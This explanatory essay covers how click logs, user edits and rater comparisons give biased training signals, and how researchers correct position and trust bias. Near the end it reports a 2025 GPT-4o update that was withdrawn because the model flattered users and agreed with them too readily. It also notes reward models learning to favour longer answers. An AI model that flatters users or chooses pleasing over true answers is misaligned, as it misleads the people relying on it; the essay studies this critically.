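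Accurate preferences are not always the best training data. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Pairwise Judgment Formulation for Semantic Embedding Model in Web Search*, trained a neural network to represent queries and page titles as lists of numbers, so that a query would lie close to relevant titles. The network learned more from comparing clicked results with those below the last click than from comparing them with skipped results, both in tests on 530,000 pairs prepared by human experts and in tests on later clicks. Joachims and colleagues had expected preferences that confirm the current order to be less useful, and they probably are for adjusting an existing ranking. Hong and colleagues suggested that their network was different because it had to learn the features, not just how to weight them.

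The main rule is still in use. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, applied it to Alibaba's Qwen App, which suggests three further changes after a user edits an image. They compared each clicked suggestion only with unclicked ones above it and obtained 173,071 pairs. They discarded 102,491 interactions, about 44 percent of those left at that stage, because no usable suggestion appeared above the click.

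Zhang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model, a program that scores suggestions so that another model can learn to write better ones. The model predicted clicks with 69.0 percent accuracy when trained on pairs chosen by the rule, up from 61.9 percent with the same number of pairs that ignored position. But on pairs where experts saw a clear difference in quality, it matched the experts' judgment only 51.5 percent of the time, and a larger version did so 56.9 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned what users found appealing rather than whether an edit was possible. For example, a user might click on a suggestion to change something that isn't in the picture.

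## What this implies for feedback collected from people

Click > Skip Above handles biased clicks by ignoring most of them. Researchers have since found ways to use the rest. Some changed what the search engine showed so that neither of two competing results benefited from its position. Others left the page unchanged and estimated how much each result's position had increased its clicks. The same problems arise with the human judgments that companies use to train language models.

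### Swapping results at random

*Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) describes a method called FairPairs. For each search, the program tosses a coin to decide whether to pair the first result with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, or the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on. It then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two results. No result moves more than one place, so the page stays nearly as good as before.

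The program counts only clicks on the lower result of a pair, because someone who clicks there has probably seen the result above. Over many searches, it compares how often people click on page X when it is directly below page Y with how often they click on Y when it is directly below X. If the rates are 12 percent and 8 percent, X is probably better. Each page was in the lower position when its clicks were counted, so position cannot explain the difference. The counts can also support the existing order, so a learning program cannot fit them all by reversing the list.

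Radlinski and Joachims proved that the page with the higher rate is the more relevant one if two assumptions hold. The first is that clicks depend on how relevant the results are, not on which pages they are. This would fail if people often skipped a page because they already knew it. The second is that a result gains more clicks when its own relevance improves than when the relevance of the result above it improves by the same amount.

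The researchers tried FairPairs for about three months on a search engine for arXiv, an archive of about 350,000 academic articles at the time. The engine recorded 44,399 queries and 48,976 clicks from people who did not know about the experiment. They had no relevance judgments, so they assumed that the fiftieth result was usually worse than the top eight and randomly swapped it with one of them. As expected, people clicked on the lower result of a pair less often when it was the fiftieth. A poor result in the upper position slightly reduced clicks on the one below it, perhaps because people gave up. This effect was much smaller, so the second assumption held.

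FairPairs needs many searches that show the same pair of results, but most queries are rare. It also cannot correct for a misleading abstract, which attracts undeserved clicks in either position.

Interleaving uses a similar idea to compare two whole rankings. Joachims used a form of it to test Striver against Google. In one common version, the program picks one ranking at random to go first and takes its top result. It then adds the other ranking's highest result not already on the page, and repeats this process, including the random choice, for the next two places. The searcher sees one ordinary list. The program credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result, and the ranking with more clicks wins that search. Each ranking goes first about half the time, so position helps both equally.

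Interleaving combines results from two rankings into one list, so the same person chooses between them. This avoids the problem Joachims had with LASER, a search engine whose three rankings he could not tell apart by click position. The clicks show which ranking people prefer, but not which individual results are good.

### Subtracting the bias

A company may not want to shuffle its results, or may already have years of logs from pages it did not shuffle. It can instead model how position affects clicks. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, used this formula for a result at rank k:

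P(click) = aₖ × relevance + bₖ

Here, relevance is the probability that a searcher would find the result relevant. The term bₖ, which represents trust bias, is the probability that a searcher looks at and clicks on an irrelevant result at rank k. The factor aₖ is how much the probability of a click rises if the result is relevant.

In the invented example below, result B is twice as relevant as result A, but A is at the top of the page.

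| | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 5 |
| Relevance | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| a | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a click | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Probability of a click ÷ chance of being seen | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| (Probability of a click − b) ÷ a | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A gets three times as many clicks as B. An older correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides a result's click rate by the chance that people look at its position. If everyone who sees a relevant result clicks on it, that chance is a + b, or 0.9 for A and 0.32 for B. Dividing by these numbers removes nearly all of the gap but still ranks A above B. Subtracting b from each click rate and then dividing by a recovers the true values.

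No single pair of divisors can correct the clicks at ranks 1 and 5 for both irrelevant and relevant results. Users would click a completely irrelevant result 30 percent of the time at rank 1 and 2 percent at rank 5, a ratio of 15. They would click a completely relevant result 90 percent of the time at rank 1 and 32 percent at rank 5, a ratio of less than three. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that inverse propensity scoring cannot remove trust bias in general.

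Their correction can be unstable when data are scarce. In the example, each click at rank 5 adds (1 − 0.02) ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, to a result's total before averaging, compared with about 1.2 at rank 1. A few stray clicks low on the page can therefore distort the estimate. Researchers often limit large weights, accepting some bias to make the estimate more stable. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (Oosterhuis, 2023) presents a method that reduces the instability by combining the click correction with a program's predictions of relevance. In tests that ranked five results, this method needed fewer than a million logged searches to match what inverse propensity scoring achieved with a billion.

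### What the corrections assume

In the formula, the probability of a click rises in a straight line with relevance. Most of the existing methods that Oosterhuis (2022) analyzed in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* adjust each click, or absence of a click, according to how the engine displayed the result, and then take an average. He proved that such methods can recover relevance only if the probability of a click has this straight-line relationship to relevance, with values of a and b that do not depend on the result's relevance.

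Some plausible behaviour fits this condition. If people read down the page and stop at their first click, then a is the probability that they clicked on nothing higher up, and b is zero. The condition fails if people read the whole page and choose one result with a probability proportional to its relevance. If the relevance of the other results adds up to 0.4, a result gets the click 33 percent of the time at relevance 0.2, 50 percent at 0.4 and 67 percent at 0.8, and no straight line fits these numbers. The Cornell students did some of both. Most took the first result that looked good enough, but often went back and forth between a few candidates first.

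Even when the formula is right, the logs may not be enough to work out a and b. Oosterhuis gave an example with four results, no trust bias and exactly known click probabilities. One page shows the results in the order A, B, C, D and another in the order B, A, D, C. The clicks are enough to work out the relevance of A and B, but they show only that C is twice as relevant as D. C would get the same clicks in third place if its relevance were 0.8 and half the searchers looked there, or if its relevance were 0.5 and 80 percent looked. Showing C or D in one of the top two places would resolve this, so modelling may still require some shuffling.

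Most click models give a single estimate for each parameter and no indication of its reliability. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, built a model that instead gives a range of plausible values, with a probability for each. They tested it on 100,000 simulated searches, using relevance ratings from two public datasets. Its estimates of position bias centred on the true values, and it predicted new clicks better than a standard model did.

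However, their model leaves out trust bias, and they simulated clicks with the same formula that the model assumes, so the test could not show how well the model would work for people who behave differently. They also acknowledged that their training method could in theory shrink each range to a single point, so the ranges are only a rough guide to uncertainty.

Relying on a wrong click model can make a ranking worse. In *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, Gupta (2025) noted that some methods guarantee that a new ranking will be at least as good as the current one, but that this guarantee can fail if users do not behave as assumed. He developed an alternative whose guarantee does not depend on a click model.

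### Joachims's work on edits

Joachims has applied relative feedback to language models in work on editing rather than on raters. That work builds on coactive learning, a theory he developed with Pannaga Shivaswamy, in which a system proposes something and the user responds with something better, though not necessarily the best possible. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) gives the example of a service that recommends one film to a customer who browses and rents another. The paper proves that the average gap between the system's proposals and the best ones can shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

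Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), including Joachims, extended this to text in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. When a user edits a model's draft, the method treats the edited version as better than the original. The edited version need not be ideal, just as a clicked result need not be. Tucker and colleagues reported that training worked even when this feedback was weak and noisy. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several other ways to learn from edits.

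An edit avoids one problem with clicks, because the user has usually read the passage they change. But they may miss an error or introduce a new one. A draft left unedited is as ambiguous as a page without clicks, since the user may have been satisfied or may have given up.

Neither the Cornell experiments nor this work on edits tested people who compare two chatbot answers. Applying the findings about clicks to these raters is an inference that needs its own evidence.

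### Raters who compare two answers

Developers commonly show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. As Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) explain in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

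The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores.

Raters' choices between two answers, like clicks, depend on what people saw and noticed. But raters have instructions to compare both answers, whereas a searcher may never look at the second result. The answers are much longer than the abstracts on a results page, so a rater can look at both answers and still miss an important part of one.

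The pairwise form does not remove bias by itself, because the formula has no term for position or length. If raters favour the answer on the left, developers can put each answer on the left half the time, as FairPairs does with search results. Random placement cannot remove a preference for long answers, because an answer is equally long on either side. The reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

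de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, found no sign of a bias towards the first or second answer. They recruited 300 people, each of whom judged ten pairs, and had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs. The text was blurred until participants moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record what they read. The researchers randomised the positions of the answers, and the choices showed no significant preference for either position (p = 0.593). With about 3,000 choices, a large bias would probably have been visible, although the blurred text may have made people read differently from ordinary raters.

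Testing one person for order bias is harder. *FiRE* (2026), a study of how to evaluate translations, tested language models for it but not human raters, because people might remember a pair when they saw it again in reverse order. Randomising the order across many people, as de Langis and colleagues did, avoids this problem but measures only their average bias.

Replacing human raters with language models does not remove bias. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested models that judge answers in several languages and found that the models favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language. When human raters considered two answers equal but a model did not, the model chose the longer one 68.7 percent of the time.

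The human raters in that test often preferred longer answers too, most often in Hindi, where they judged the longer answer more relevant 85.6 percent of the time. A longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for, so this preference is not necessarily bias. To isolate the effect of length, researchers would have to compare answers with the same content but different amounts of padding.

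Confident wording could mislead raters in a similar way, especially when they cannot check the facts. De Langis and colleagues did not test this, because they did not vary how confident the answers sounded.

Raters also disagree much more than the Cornell judges did. In the experiment by de Langis and colleagues, people's choices matched the original label for the same pair only 59 percent of the time, whereas the judges in Phase I agreed with each other 89.5 percent of the time. The gap is partly because the Cornell judges assessed results for questions with definite answers and could declare ties, which the researchers then excluded. Comparisons are also not always more reliable than ratings. De Langis and colleagues cited earlier research that favoured comparisons, but also a 2025 study by Dsouza and Kovatchev that found the two about equally reliable.

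### What people read before they choose

Raters often decide before they have finished reading. de Langis and colleagues found that people skipped more words towards the end of an answer. A serious error there could therefore go unnoticed. People also skipped more words in the answer they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6), and they went back to the chosen answer more often (38.4 percent of cases, against 25.4 percent for the rejected one). However, people who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the text as people who disagreed, so skipping did not clearly make the judgments less consistent.

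Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to estimate where 59 online workers looked as they questioned language models. In 695 of the 1,336 tasks, the workers compared two answers side by side. They paid most attention to the early part of an answer. In the right-hand answer they concentrated on the opening words, and in the left-hand one on the end of the first line and the start of the next few. They also read the left-hand answer faster. Some workers read steadily to the end, while others barely read the answer at all.

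A reward model that used only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. A model that also used mouse and eye movements reached 64 percent. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. People may read on because they already like an answer, so this does not show that attention caused the preference.

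Mouse movements were more useful than gaze overall, mainly because people had to scroll through long answers. Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Their scores rose by an average of 0.35 points on a ten-point scale with predictions that used mouse movements but not gaze, and by 0.12 with predictions from text alone. Another language model gave all the scores, so they may partly reflect its biases.

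Laboratory equipment can track gaze more precisely. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues recorded 24 people as they read answers to 360 prompts, and found that they read preferred answers differently from the others. Unlike people using a chatbot, the participants had to rate the two answers one after the other before choosing, which made them less likely to overlook one.

### Thumbs-up as an absolute judgment

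Many chatbots collect explicit feedback by letting users mark a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of users do so. The ratings can mislead if people rate some kinds of answer more often than others. Suppose one style of answer satisfies 60 percent of users and another satisfies 50 percent, but satisfied users press thumbs-up 1 percent of the time for the first style and 3 percent for the second. The second style will get thumbs-up at two and a half times the rate of the first, even though it satisfies fewer people.

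*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same difficulty with behaviour such as copying an answer. A satisfied user may not copy the answer, so the absence of copying is not a clear sign of failure. What users write next can be more informative, but it is not a dependable training signal either. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the content of users' follow-up messages, such as requests for clarification, which improved performance on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

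In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down responses. It believed that such feedback could favour agreeable answers, and that its changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, the episode does not show how much of the problem came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

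Asking people to compare answers would not necessarily have prevented this. A person who gives flattery a thumbs-up may also choose the more flattering of two answers, and may prefer a false answer to a true one if it is more pleasant to read. The Cornell researchers could check clicks against the opinions of judges who had not seen Google's ranking. But when developers train a model to match raters' preferences, they cannot find an error that all raters share by asking more raters, so they also need to check the facts.
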